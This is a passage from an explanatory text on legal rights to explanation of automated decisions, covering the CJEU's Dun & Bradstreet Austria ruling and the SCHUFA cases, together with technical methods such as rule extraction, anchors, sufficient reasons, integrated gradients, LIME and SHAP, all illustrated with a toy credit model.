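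They had two main arguments. The first was that the GDPR mentions a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" only in recital 71, and recitals are not binding on their own. The legislators had discussed putting such a safeguard in the binding text but did not. The second was that Articles 13 and 14 apply before any decision is made, so the information they require must be general. Article 15 uses identical words, so it should require the same information.

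Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles answered later that year that information is "meaningful" only if it means something to the person who receives it. It should at least help them use their other rights, including the right to contest a decision. Nobody can contest a refusal effectively without knowing what led to it. They also doubted that one could separate the system from the decision so neatly. If a program always gives the same output for the same input, a full account of how it works, together with the person's data, determines the result.

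This works for the running example, where anyone who has the rule and the applicant's three answers can derive the refusal. It works less well for the larger lender with the 4,000-branch tree, because few applicants could find their own path through it. A general explanation can therefore contain the specific one in a form that most applicants can't use. Selbst and Powles's argument from the purpose of the right is stronger.

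The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which gives binding interpretations of EU law, settled the main question in February 2025. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* held that Article 15 gives a person "a genuine right to an explanation". The right covers both how the mechanism behind an automated decision works and the decision's result. The judges use "mechanism" loosely, without any theory of parts and their roles. They used recital 71 to interpret the binding text and reasoned, much as Selbst and Powles had, that people must understand the reasons for a decision before they can contest it. They agreed with the other side that Articles 13, 14 and 15 belong together, but did not conclude that all three permit only general information.

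### The claim of equal weighting

The case began when a mobile phone operator in Austria refused to conclude or extend a €10-a-month contract with a customer, whom the judgment calls CK, because an automated assessment had found her not creditworthy enough. A credit agency now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria had made the assessment. CK complained to the data-protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The agency went to court and argued that a trade secret entitled it to say no more than it already had.

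The agency had told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found this insufficient, because CK could not understand from it how her score had come about. That judgment became final, but the agency added nothing to its explanation. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, nevertheless considered that the agency had fulfilled its duty to explain. CK then sued in the Vienna Administrative Court, which had to work out what more the agency was required to tell her.

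In the running example, telling the applicant that the lender gave the three inputs equal weight would convey little. Each "yes" would count as one point, but the lender might require at least one point for approval, at least two, or all three. The applicant was refused with one point, which rules out only the first possibility, so they still would not know whether a steady income would have been enough.

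The claim would also be false, because the model approves someone with a clean record and a steady income but refuses someone with a steady income and a long stay, even though both have two points. The applicant could not discover this from a single refusal.

CK had a similar reason for suspicion. The information the agency sent her, including a score, showed that her credit standing was very good, but the profile behind the refusal rated her unable to pay €10 a month. The Vienna court saw clear signs that the agency's information was untrue. It asked the CJEU what "meaningful information" must contain and whether a person must be able to check it.

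An expert appointed by the Vienna court proposed a minimum disclosure that treats "logic" as a computing procedure. The agency should disclose the data it had processed to form each factor (such as date of birth, address and sex), the mathematical formula behind the score, the value it had assigned to CK for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. It should also provide a list of the scores it had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, as test cases that CK could use to verify the other information.

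### Procedure and principles

The CJEU began with the wording, which differs between the official languages. The word for "meaningful" suggests usefulness in some versions, such as the French, Dutch and Portuguese, relevance in the Romanian, and importance in the Spanish and Polish. In English and German, it can refer either to how intelligible the information is or to its value. The judges treated these meanings as complementary, so an explanation has to satisfy all of them.

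The judges treated "logic" in the same way. In paragraph 42, they wrote that the phrase is so general that it can cover "a wide range of 'logics'" concerning the use of data to reach a result by automated means. The Czech version uses a word that translates as "procedure", and the Polish version uses one that translates as "principles". The judges drew on both to define "logic involved" as all relevant information about the procedure and principles by which the company automatically used personal data to obtain a specific result.

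"Procedure" corresponds fairly well to the computing procedure. "Principles" is broader and could mean the decision rule or the design rationale behind it. The definition doesn't require formal inference, so it applies to a program that only adds up weights. It doesn't require a justification either, although the judges wanted people to understand the reasons for a decision so that they could contest it.

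In its final form, the right is to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied". The word "actually" was important for CK because if the agency had obtained one result by equal weighting and the phone company had relied on another, an account of the first calculation, however clear, would not explain the refusal. The judges held that the agency must explain how the actual profile came about, and that an explanation of the difference between the two results falls within the "logic involved". In this reference's terms, they required the explanation to be faithful to the calculation behind the decision.

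The judges also required that a person be able to understand the explanation. Under Article 12 of the GDPR, information must be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible. According to paragraph 59, a company cannot meet this standard by merely communicating a complex formula or describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. A patient who receives a record of every multiplication behind her mammogram result would therefore still lack the explanation that EU law promises, even though the record is complete. The judges cited official guidelines under which the company should find simple ways to convey the rationale or criteria behind a decision, but need not disclose the full algorithm.

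The judges neither adopted nor rejected the expert's list. The formula would not be enough without an explanation, but paragraph 59 does not rule out giving both, and someone who wants to check an explanation may well need the formula. On the Vienna court's concern about checking, the judges pointed out that another part of Article 15 already lets people see their personal data and verify that they are correct. That does much less for someone who suspects that the agency has misdescribed its calculation than for someone who suspects a wrong date of birth.

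The judges then said that an adequate explanation must let the person understand which of their personal data the company used and how. The company must explain this even if the operations are complex. For profiling like CK's, the judges suggest in paragraph 62 that a court "could" find it sufficient to tell her the extent to which different data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, similar to what Wachter and Mittelstadt proposed with Chris Russell after the 2017 dispute.

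The suggestion is sensible for someone who wants the contract, but it does not quite fit the rest of the judgment. Suppose a second lender really does give the three inputs equal weight and approves anyone with at least two points. Both lenders could truthfully tell the refused applicant that a steady income or a long stay would have brought approval. Both would still refuse if the only change were that the applicant's record was not clean. The two models give different results only for people with a steady income, a long stay and no clean record, and no single change to the applicant's data would reveal that difference. The counterfactual answer would therefore be correct even if the lender's account of its weighting were false, and CK went to court over that kind of complaint. Paragraph 62 seems best read as describing one acceptable element of an explanation. The judges left the assessment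 to the Vienna court and did not say that describing the effect of changed data would always be enough.

The judgment also deals with secrecy. If a company believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law generally excluded the right of access where it would compromise a business secret. The CJEU held that such a rule is incompatible with the GDPR because a national legislature cannot decide the outcome of that balancing in advance.

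### When a credit agency has to explain

A bank that refuses a loan often relies on a score from a credit agency. The bank can refer the applicant to the agency, and the agency can reply that the bank made the decision. The CJEU closed most of this gap in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21). It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if a third party, such as a bank, draws strongly on the score when it decides. The agency then owes the applicant an explanation of the logic involved.

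The applicant still had to show that the bank had relied on the score, which is difficult from outside the bank. Four claimants brought this problem to the Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which ruled on 21 October 2026. *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) describes the written reasons, which are almost identical across the cases.

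In 2023, SCHUFA had sent each claimant a letter with a table of the scores it had given to companies in the previous twelve months. The table showed a rating level, a probability that the person would meet their obligations, and a risk rating for each type of data, including past payment defaults, credit activity in the previous year, the amount of credit in use and the length of the credit history. Schebitz (2026) reports in *SCHUFA-Auskunft* that the claimants wanted to know about the procedure behind these figures. The Higher Regional Court in Dresden ordered SCHUFA to tell them more, and SCHUFA appealed.

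SCHUFA won the appeals, but the court's reasoning was less favourable to it than the result. According to Rijo, the judges held that if a score really decided whether a company would deal with someone, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed those ratings. It cannot refuse by simply declaring the method a business secret. This is a considerable change from 2014, when the same court, applying older German law, allowed SCHUFA to keep the weighting of individual elements secret.

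*SCHUFA-Urteil* (Nicolas, 2026) reports from the court's press release that the judges also considered the 2023 letters insufficient wherever the right exists. The letters were fairly detailed. Suppose the lender in the running example wrote, "Record: low risk. Income: high risk. Length of stay: high risk. Overall: refused." Even if all of this were correct, the applicant would not know whether either high-risk rating was enough for a refusal or whether it took both. The German judges require SCHUFA to explain how the ratings combine, which this letter leaves out.

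The duty arises only if the score was decisive for something with significant consequences, such as a company's refusal to sign a contract, and the claimant must prove this. The judges require little proof, however. If the claimant shows that SCHUFA sent a score to a company and that an unfavourable decision followed soon afterwards, a court will presume that the score was decisive. Hesse (2026), in *SCHUFA vor Gericht*, points out that outsiders could hardly ever prove how much weight a company had given to a score. The judges named six higher regional courts that had demanded too much proof.

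The Dresden court now has to examine whether these conditions hold for each score. Where they do, it must decide how detailed the explanation has to be, which the Federal Court of Justice left open. The claimants have to redraft two requests that the judges found too vague. The judges doubted that the right extends to the "base score", because SCHUFA calculates it only for consumers themselves, and a company that never receives a score can hardly base a refusal on it.

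Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, had made a similar distinction on 11 June 2026. A mail-order company had looked up a man's credit score in April 2019, and two years later he asked the credit agency for information about it. A lower court had ruled in his favour because companies generally treat such scores as decisive when choosing which payment methods to offer. On appeal, the agency asked whether it was enough that it might "somehow, somewhere, sometime" have contributed to an automated decision about him. The judges held that it was not, and annulled the ruling because the lower court had not established that anyone had made a specific decision about him based on the score.

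The lawyer Beata Hubrig objects to this approach in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (2026). Hubrig welcomes the easier proof but argues that the German judgments reduce a right of self-determination to a means of limiting damage afterwards. People who want to know how SCHUFA rates them must wait until they lose a loan or a flat. The objection has force, because someone who understood the weighting beforehand might avoid the refusal. The GDPR's wording also leaves some room for a broader right, because it requires companies to provide the information "at least" where there is an automated decision under Article 22. But both courts followed the more obvious reading. Even without a refusal, people can still obtain a copy of their data and correct errors in it.

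For consumer loans, the threshold may soon matter less. The new right under the Consumer Credit Directive is against the lender, and it applies whether or not the lender refused the loan and however strongly it relied on the score. A German provision on scoring also took effect on 20 November 2026. An earlier draft, which lapsed with the previous parliament, would have required agencies to disclose the weighting of the criteria that most influence a score, according to lecture slides by Blasek (2025).

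### The models behind the cases

None of these courts had to deal with a deep neural network. The Dun & Bradstreet judgment does not identify the type of model, but the expert's list of factors, values and intervals suggests a scorecard, in which each piece of data earns a set number of points. Rijo reports that SCHUFA uses a statistical procedure that compares a person's data with groups of people who had similar data in the past. Such a system can still be large. According to Blasek, SCHUFA's older scores used more than 250 criteria across six industries.

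No court appears to have ruled yet on what "the logic involved" requires when the model is a deep network. The CJEU's statement that complexity is no excuse would presumably apply, so a lender could not refuse to explain its network. The German requirement would be harder to apply. An agency using a scorecard can report how many points each type of data contributed. In a network the inputs interact, so the lender has no single weight for "income" to look up and disclose. It would have to choose a method for calculating one, and different methods can assign different weights to the same input for the same refusal.

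## Explanation by rules and logical reasons

A lender can describe how its network behaves even if the network has no single weight for income. The lender can fit a short set of rules to the network's outputs and measure how often the two agree, or prove which of an applicant's answers were enough to produce a particular refusal. Both descriptions are only about behaviour, so they can be true even if nothing inside the network resembles a rule.

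### Extracting rules from a trained model

In 1995 Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik presented TREPAN, an early method for turning a trained neural network into a decision tree. TREPAN learns the tree from the network's answers instead of the true outcomes of past cases, which an ordinary tree-learning program would use. If a branch has too few cases to learn from, TREPAN generates new ones and runs the network on them. Tests in the tree can also take the form "at least m of these n conditions hold".

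Tests that count how many conditions hold can make a rule much shorter. Suppose a lender has thirty yes/no inputs and approves anyone with at least fifteen "yes" answers. That rule fits on one line. Written as a list of alternatives, each naming the inputs that must all be "yes", it needs 155,117,520 entries, one for every set of fifteen inputs. Whether a model has a short rule therefore depends partly on the form the rule has to take.

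In the running example, a program can query the model on all eight rows. The best tree with one test is the earlier surrogate, "approve whenever the record is clean", whose fidelity (its rate of agreement with the model) is seven in eight. A tree that tests the record, then income, then length of stay has 100% fidelity.

An overall fidelity figure can hide large differences between people. *ReasonX* (2026) therefore defines fidelity separately for each leaf (the end of a branch). In the one-question tree, the leaf for people without a clean record matches the model on all four of its rows, but the leaf for people with a clean record matches on only three of four, the exception being the refused applicant. Fidelity also depends on who applies. If four in ten real applicants have the same answers as the refused applicant, the tree agrees with the model on only 60% of all applicants.

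The lender can spot this error because the tree predicts an approval but the model refused. A surrogate that gives the right output for a wrong reason is harder to spot. The rule "Refuse anyone with a short stay" fits this refusal, but the model approves recent movers who have a clean record and a steady income.

For some models, a program can eliminate the error. Many credit models are ensembles, which combine the outputs of many decision trees. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a 2020 method by Vidal and Schiffer that converts an ensemble into the smallest single tree with identical outputs. Even checking whether a given tree matches an ensemble is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case. The smallest exact tree can also be far too large to read, like the 4,000-branch tree in the earlier example.

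Deep networks are harder to approximate with rules. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) fitted surrogate models around individual inputs, for networks of increasing depth. The fidelity of ordinary decision trees levelled off or fell once the network had two or three layers. Each split in such a tree tests one feature, so the tree can only approximate a curved boundary in steps.

Some recent rule extraction does much better by using rules about features inside the network. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) examined large networks that can classify the rows of tables they were not trained on. It tested whether a rule tracked how strongly the model favoured each class as well as its answers, came within three percentage points of its accuracy across 49 datasets, agreed with it closely, and still matched it after the researchers disabled the components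 not named in the rule. For one family of models, a rule based on a typical example of each class passed all four tests. But because the rule refers to internal features, it would mean nothing to a loan applicant.

Renftle, Trittenbach and colleagues (2024), in *What do algorithms explain?*, separate these two difficulties. Approximation is finding a simple function that behaves like the model, and translation is stating that function in attributes people can interpret. The running example needs no translation because its inputs are ordinary facts about a person, but a rule about the brightness of pixel 311 would need a lot.

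A surrogate with high fidelity to a model can still miss what makes the model useful. *Faithful to What?* (2025) reports a linear surrogate that closely matched a network trained to predict medical insurance costs, scoring 0.92 out of 1, but predicted the actual costs less accurately than the network did. The small part of the network's behaviour that the surrogate missed may have been the reason to use a network instead of a linear model.

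### Rules that usually hold

A lender can explain one refusal without rules that cover every applicant. In 2018, Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin proposed a local method that explains a single output with conditions they called anchors. An anchor is a set of conditions, all true of the input in question, under which the model gives the same output with at least a stated probability, such as 95%. Its precision is the share of inputs meeting the conditions that receive that output, and its coverage is the share of all inputs that meet the conditions. A program estimates precision by running the model on sampled inputs, and looks for the conditions with the widest coverage whose precision reaches the stated probability.

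If all eight rows of the running example are equally common, some candidate anchors for the refusal score as follows.

| Conditions | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 100% |
| Clean record | 25% | 50% |
| Short stay | 75% | 50% |
| No steady income and a short stay | 100% | 25% |

Only the last row reaches 95%. The result can change with the applicants, even when the model stays the same. If only 2% of recent movers who apply have both a clean record and a steady income, then "short stay, therefore refused" has a precision of 98% and wider coverage. An auditor who wants to know how the lender treats recent movers would find that rule informative, but the refused applicant would not learn from it that a steady income would have been enough.

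A related method, LORE, adds rules for the opposite outcome. For this applicant, it could pair "refuse if there is no steady income and a short stay" with "approve if there is a clean record and a steady income". *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (Prajescu and Confalonieri, 2025) describes explicit rules as particularly suitable for civil-law systems and points out that people who receive only example cases have to work out the rule themselves. However, LORE learns its rules from a local surrogate, so they are not guaranteed to hold for the model itself.

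*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) tested how often an anchor fully determines a network's output. It used 100 images from each of three collections and let the pixels outside the anchor change only very slightly. The anchor determined the output for 25% of handwritten digits, 17% of traffic signs and 3% of small colour photographs. This does not refute the method, which claims only that an anchor makes the output highly probable, while the test counts a single exception as a failure. But reading an anchor as "these pixels made it a seven" usually overstates what it shows. An anchor can also meet its probability threshold and still be uninformative.

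Anchors are much faster to compute than proofs that a set of pixels is enough. Finding an anchor took about half a second for a digit and 0.14 seconds for a traffic sign, while a proof took two minutes for a digit and nearly three hours for a sign.

### Sufficient reasons and their duals

The proofs concern sufficient reasons, a term from Adnan Darwiche and Auguste Hirth. Alexey Ignatiev, Nina Narodytska and Joao Marques-Silva had defined the same thing in 2019 as an abductive explanation. Write f for the model and v for the applicant's answers. A set S of inputs is a sufficient reason for the output f(v) if it meets two conditions:

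- For every possible input x, if x has the same values as v on all the inputs in S, then f(x) = f(v).
- No smaller set contained in S has this property.

*From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) points out that without the second condition, the complete list of inputs would always qualify as an explanation.

The applicant had a clean record, no steady income and a short stay. The lack of a steady income does not guarantee refusal on its own, because the model approves people without one if they have a clean record and a long stay. The short stay does not guarantee refusal either, because the model approves people with a short stay if they have a clean record and a steady income. Together, they guarantee refusal whether or not the record is clean. The refusal therefore has exactly one sufficient reason, the lack of a steady income together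 with the short stay. The clean record is not part of that reason, although some attribution methods still give it a score.

*On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) calls the dual notion a contrastive explanation. This is a set of inputs whose values can be changed to produce a different output while all other inputs stay the same, and no smaller set within it can do so. The refusal has two contrastive explanations, income alone and length of stay alone.

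Sufficient reasons and flips determine each other. Every sufficient reason is a minimal set of inputs that overlaps with every flip, and vice versa. Here, a set that overlaps with both {income} and {stay} has to contain both inputs, which gives the sufficient reason again. The overlap is needed because the output is guaranteed only when at least one input in every flip is held fixed.

The applicant's clean record is irrelevant to the refusal but matters for a future approval. Ignatiev and colleagues propose stating a change together with the facts that must stay the same. Here, the explanation would be that a steady income brings approval if the record stays clean, regardless of the length of stay. This is more useful than stating the change alone, because the applicant also learns that the record must stay clean.

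*Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) notes that many outputs have more than one sufficient reason. Suppose a lender refuses an applicant who has no clean record, no steady income and a short stay. The lack of a clean record is a sufficient reason for the refusal, and so is the lack of steady income together with the short stay. If the lender mentions only the record, the applicant may spend years repairing it and then be refused again. The first explanation was true and contained nothing superfluous, but it left out the other sufficient reason. A lender that wants to help such an applicant should list all the sufficient reasons or give the changes that would flip the decision.

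A sufficient reason also guarantees only the class of the output, not the model's confidence in it, as *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) points out. In the toy lender, the refused applicant scored 1.6 and the person with three "no" answers scored 0, against a threshold of 2.5. "No steady income and a short stay" covers both refusals but does not show that the first was much closer to an approval.

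### How a solver finds a reason

A realistic model has too many possible inputs to list, so researchers use solvers, which are programs that search for values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic constraints or prove that none exist. The usual procedure, which Bassan and colleagues describe, starts with all the input values fixed and tries to release them one at a time. For each one, the solver looks for a case in which the output changes while the remaining fixed values stay the same. The value is kept in the reason if the solver finds such a case and dropped if it proves there is none.

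With the toy lender's weights, the search takes three steps:

1. Release the record. The score is then 1.6 or 0, never above 2.5, so the record goes.
2. Release income as well. A clean record and a steady income give 2.6, which is an approval, so income stays in.
3. Release length of stay instead. A clean record and a long stay also give 2.6, so length of stay stays in.

This leaves "no steady income and a short stay". The order in which the program tries to release the answers doesn't matter here, but it does for the person with three "no" answers. If the program tries the record first, it will return income and length of stay, but if it tries the record last, it will return the record alone. Two lenders with the same model could therefore send this person different letters, and both letters would be correct.

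For a neural network, the constraints describe every unit. *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard encoding. A typical unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the total if it is positive, and zero otherwise. The solver receives these two cases for each unit, the permitted range of each input, and the requirement that the output differ from the one being explained. Each unit can double the number of combinations to consider, which makes deep networks difficult for the solver.

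Their own method also produces conditions that relate inputs to each other. For the toy lender, one such reason could be "1.6 × record + income + stay is at most 2.5". It covers every refusal, whereas the sufficient reason covers only people with no steady income and a short stay. In this example, however, the condition only restates the model's formula.

### The cost of certainty

Releasing inputs one at a time takes one query per input, and each query about a network is NP-complete. The resulting reason contains nothing superfluous, but it is not always the shortest. Finding the shortest is harder. Pablo Barceló and colleagues showed in 2020 that for neural networks in general the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-hard, a level of difficulty above NP. It requires deciding whether there is a set of at most k inputs such that the output stays the same for every combination of values of the others. *Do Feature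 Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) explains that, as a consequence, under standard assumptions even a program that could answer each query instantly would need exponentially many queries in the worst case.

Finding the shortest reason is hard when inputs interact. Some networks compute a separate contribution from each input and add these up, as the toy lender does before it applies its threshold. For these networks, the number of queries needed to find the shortest reason grows only in proportion to the number of inputs. Refaeli and colleagues proved that the full difficulty returns once inputs can interact, even in small groups with a fixed size limit. They also found that the problem becomes manageable again if these groups overlap very little. A lender that expects to have to give people proofs could choose its model with this in mind.

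By late 2026, researchers had computed sufficient reasons for image classifiers of modest size. Bassan and colleagues took about twenty minutes to compute each reason for a colour-photograph network with about 4.2 million weights in its largest layer. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) handled a small residual network, a design with shortcuts between layers, on which exact methods ran out of time or memory. It used quick, cautious estimates of the network's output, so it never left out a pixel that mattered but could keep pixels that didn't. The search took about 32 minutes per photograph and left out an average of 476 of the 1,024 pixels, so more than half of the picture remained in the reason. Kolárik and colleagues trained networks of up to fourteen layers, but describe the resulting explanations as "large and complex".

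Solvers can check single properties of larger networks. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) reports checks on image networks with 14.4 to 31.6 million parameters, using the program α,β-CROWN. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) lists Transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, among the designs this program supports. But each check is only one step in the search for a reason, which could take 4,096 steps for a picture of 64 by 64 pixels. The early language model GPT-3 is also more than 5,000 times as large as the largest of these image networks.

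The length of sufficient reasons seems to me a more serious problem than the time needed to compute them, because faster solvers or better hardware would not make them shorter. Ignatiev and colleagues trained tiny networks, with at most 1,121 parameters, on 21 datasets that had 27 inputs on average. The sufficient reasons contained almost 20 inputs on average, while the changes that flipped the output contained about two, and at least half of those changes contained just one. A refused applicant could easily use the information that one different answer would have brought approval, but few people could do anything with the equally certain information that twenty of their answers together guaranteed the refusal.

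### Inputs that never occur

A sufficient reason has to hold for every possible combination of the other inputs, including combinations that no real person has. Suppose the lender counts a stay as long after two years, and counts income as steady only if the applicant shows three years of payslips sent to the present address. Then nobody with a steady income has a short stay, so two of the eight rows never occur. In the other six, every applicant with a short stay is refused, so for real applicants the short stay alone is a sufficient reason. The standard definition adds the lack of a steady income only because the model would approve an applicant with a steady income and a short stay, who cannot exist. For the same reason, nobody could follow the corresponding flip, "get a steady income and change nothing else".

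*Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) measured this effect for a related type of explanation, minimal sets of inputs that caused an output. When the search treated the inputs as causally independent of each other, it found 59% more causes, and these were 20% larger on average. It recovered only 33% of the true minimal causes.

One reply is to give the solver constraints that rule out impossible combinations. Ignatiev and colleagues cite several methods for this, including one that extracts the constraints from data. The explanation then depends on the constraints being correct. If an applicant does have both a steady income and a short stay, perhaps because the lender accepted other evidence of income, the proof no longer covers everyone with a short stay. The unrestricted version is still useful to an auditor who worries about forged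 or unusual applications and wants a guarantee that covers inputs nobody has sent yet.

With images, almost every combination of pixel values is meaningless noise, so researchers commonly let the pixels outside the reason vary only within a small distance of the original picture. Bassan and colleagues did this, and their reasons still contained an average of 204 of the 784 pixels for digits and 308 of 1,024 for photographs. The restriction also weakens the claim considerably, from "these pixels make the picture a seven" to "the network will still answer 'seven' if these pixels stay the same and the others barely change".

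### Reasons that hold with a probability

Another reply is to give up certainty. A probabilistic reason is a set of inputs that, once fixed, keeps the output the same with at least a chosen probability, given some assumption about how common the values of the other inputs are. It resembles an anchor, but the aim is to calculate the probability or prove a bound on it, whereas the anchor method estimates it from samples. Combinations of values that never occur have a probability of zero and don't affect the result, while rare ones affect it little. The reasons can also be shorter, because they no longer need extra inputs to cover a few unusual cases.

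The calculation can be harder than finding an ordinary sufficient reason, since the solver must count the cases that keep the output rather than find one that changes it. Someone must also choose the probability and the population. Fixing more of a person's own answers can make the output less certain, which never happens with ordinary sufficient reasons.

In the running example, if all eight rows are equally common, the model refuses 75% of people with a short stay, so "short stay" is a probabilistic reason for the refusal at a threshold of 70%. But among people who also have a clean record, as this applicant does, the model refuses only half. The 75% includes people without a clean record, whom the model refuses whatever their length of stay. A lender that gives a probabilistic reason should therefore also report how often it holds among people who share the applicant's other important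 answers.

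## Explanation by feature attribution

A deep network has no single weight for an input such as income, but several methods can calculate a single number for it. These numbers, called feature attributions, are positive for inputs that pushed the output up and negative for inputs that pushed it down. The heatmaps that some medical software lays over X-rays are also attributions, with one number per pixel. The methods give different results mainly because each compares the input with something different.

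### Slopes and paths

The simplest attribution is the gradient, ∂f/∂xᵢ, which measures how fast the output f changes when the input xᵢ changes slightly and the other inputs stay fixed. Backpropagation computes the gradients for all inputs in a single backward pass, so they take little computation even for a large network.

For the toy lender's score, the gradient is the three weights, 1.6, 1.0 and 1.0, for every applicant. A gradient has no baseline because it describes only the model's behaviour close to one input. It has to be taken on the score rather than the decision, because the decision changes only at the threshold and its gradient is zero everywhere else.

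Even the gradient of the score can be zero for an input that matters. Suppose another lender's score rises by one point for every €10,000 of income up to €30,000 and then stays level. For an applicant who earns €60,000, the gradient with respect to income is zero, although income added three points to their score.

Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan proposed integrated gradients in 2017 to deal with this problem. The user picks a baseline input x′, such as a black image, and the method adds up the slopes along a straight line from x′ to the actual input x:

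IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

For the applicant with €60,000 and a baseline of no income, the slope is one point per €10,000 on the first half of the line and zero on the second. The average slope is half a point per €10,000, which over €60,000 gives the missing three points. The attributions always add up to the difference between the outputs for x and x′, a property called completeness.

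*Achieving descriptive accuracy in explanations via argumentation* summarises two further axioms behind the method. Sensitivity requires a non-zero attribution for a feature if the input and the baseline differ only in that feature and get different outputs. It also requires a zero attribution for any variable the function does not depend on. Implementation invariance requires identical attributions for two networks that give the same output for every input, even if they are built differently.

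The axioms do not specify the baseline, and the attributions depend heavily on it. If the baseline is an applicant who answers "no" three times, integrated gradients assigns 1.6 to the refused applicant's clean record and 0 to each of the other two inputs. If the baseline applicant answers "yes" three times, it assigns 0 to the record and −1.0 to each of the other two inputs.

### LIME

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016, needs no access to the model's interior. It works in four steps:

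1. Make many altered copies of the input, for instance by changing some answers or greying out patches of an image.
2. Run the model on every copy.
3. Give each copy a weight that falls with its distance from the original.
4. Fit a weighted sum g to the model's outputs, so that g minimises Σ π(z)(f(z) − g(z))², where π(z) is the weight of copy z. Usually g may use only a few features.

The coefficients of g are the attributions. LIME thus attempts the approximation that Renftle and colleagues describe, but only near one input.

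LIME requires a choice of neighbourhood width, just as integrated gradients requires a choice of baseline. In the running example, LIME can use all eight rows as the copies. With a wide neighbourhood, where each changed answer halves a row's weight, the fitted coefficients are +0.56 for the clean record and −0.44 each for the lack of a steady income and the short stay. With a narrow one, where each changed answer cuts the weight to a tenth, they are +0.17, −0.83 and −0.83. Narrowing the neighbourhood therefore changes the record from the most important input to the least important, and nothing about the lender or the applicant determines which width is right.

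### SHAP and the Shapley formula

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide the proceeds of a joint venture among its members. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee adapted it in 2017 as SHAP, which treats a model's inputs as the members and its output as the proceeds.

For a set S of inputs, let v(S) be the model's average output when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and a background fills in the rest. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) notes that the background can be a single state, such as all zeros, or a set of states, such as a sample of the training data. With n inputs in total, forming the set N, the attribution for input i is

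φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], summed over all sets S ⊆ N that leave out i.

We can compute the formula's result by starting from the average output, revealing the applicant's answers one at a time, and noting how far each answer moves the average. Because the movement depends on which answers are already known, we repeat this for every possible order and take each answer's mean movement.

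Assume that the three inputs in the running example are independent and that each is equally likely to be "yes" or "no". Approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0.

| Answers known | Average output |
|---|---|
| None | 3/8 |
| Clean record | 3/4 |
| No steady income | 1/4 |
| Short stay | 1/4 |
| Clean record, no steady income | 1/2 |
| Clean record, short stay | 1/2 |
| No steady income, short stay | 0 |
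| All three | 0 |

With three inputs, the factorials give a weight of 1/3 to revealing an answer first, 1/6 to revealing it after one particular other answer, and 1/3 to revealing it last. The sums are:

- Clean record: 1/3 × (3/4 − 3/8) + 1/6 × (1/2 − 1/4) + 1/6 × (1/2 − 1/4) + 1/3 × (0 − 0) = 3/24 + 1/24 + 1/24 + 0 = +5/24.
- No steady income: 1/3 × (1/4 − 3/8) + 1/6 × (1/2 − 3/4) + 1/6 × (0 − 1/4) + 1/3 × (0 − 1/2) = −1/24 − 1/24 − 1/24 − 4/24 = −7/24.
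- Short stay: −7/24, by the same calculation, because the model treats income and length of stay alike.

The three attributions add up to −9/24, or −3/8, which is the applicant's output of 0 minus the average output of 3/8.

According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), Shapley values are the only attributions that have all four of these properties:

- Efficiency: the attributions add up to the output minus the average output.
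- Symmetry: two inputs that contribute equally to every set get the same attribution.
- Uninformativeness: an input that never changes the model's output gets zero.
- Additivity: if a model's output is the sum of two other models' outputs, its attributions are the sums of theirs.

This uniqueness holds only once v is fixed. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that how to fill in the absent inputs is a modelling decision, and that each background defines a different target.

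The attributions also depend on which output is explained. *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* explains that, for a linear model, a SHAP value is the coefficient times the input's value, minus the average of that product. For the toy lender's score, this gives +0.8 for the clean record and −0.5 for each of the other two inputs. So the record has the largest attribution when SHAP explains the score and the smallest when it explains the decision.

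An exact calculation needs 2ⁿ⁻¹ sets for each input, which is more than 500 million for a lender's model with thirty inputs. Practical tools therefore estimate the values or exploit the structure of a particular type of model. Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP, for example, is LIME with the copies weighted so that the fitted coefficients equal the Shapley values.

### A score for an input that made no difference

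In the running example, the clean record scores +5/24, but changing it alone would not reverse the refusal. It also isn't part of any sufficient reason for the refusal. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, call such a feature irrelevant to the prediction and argue that it should score zero. They also found the reverse error, where a relevant feature scores zero.

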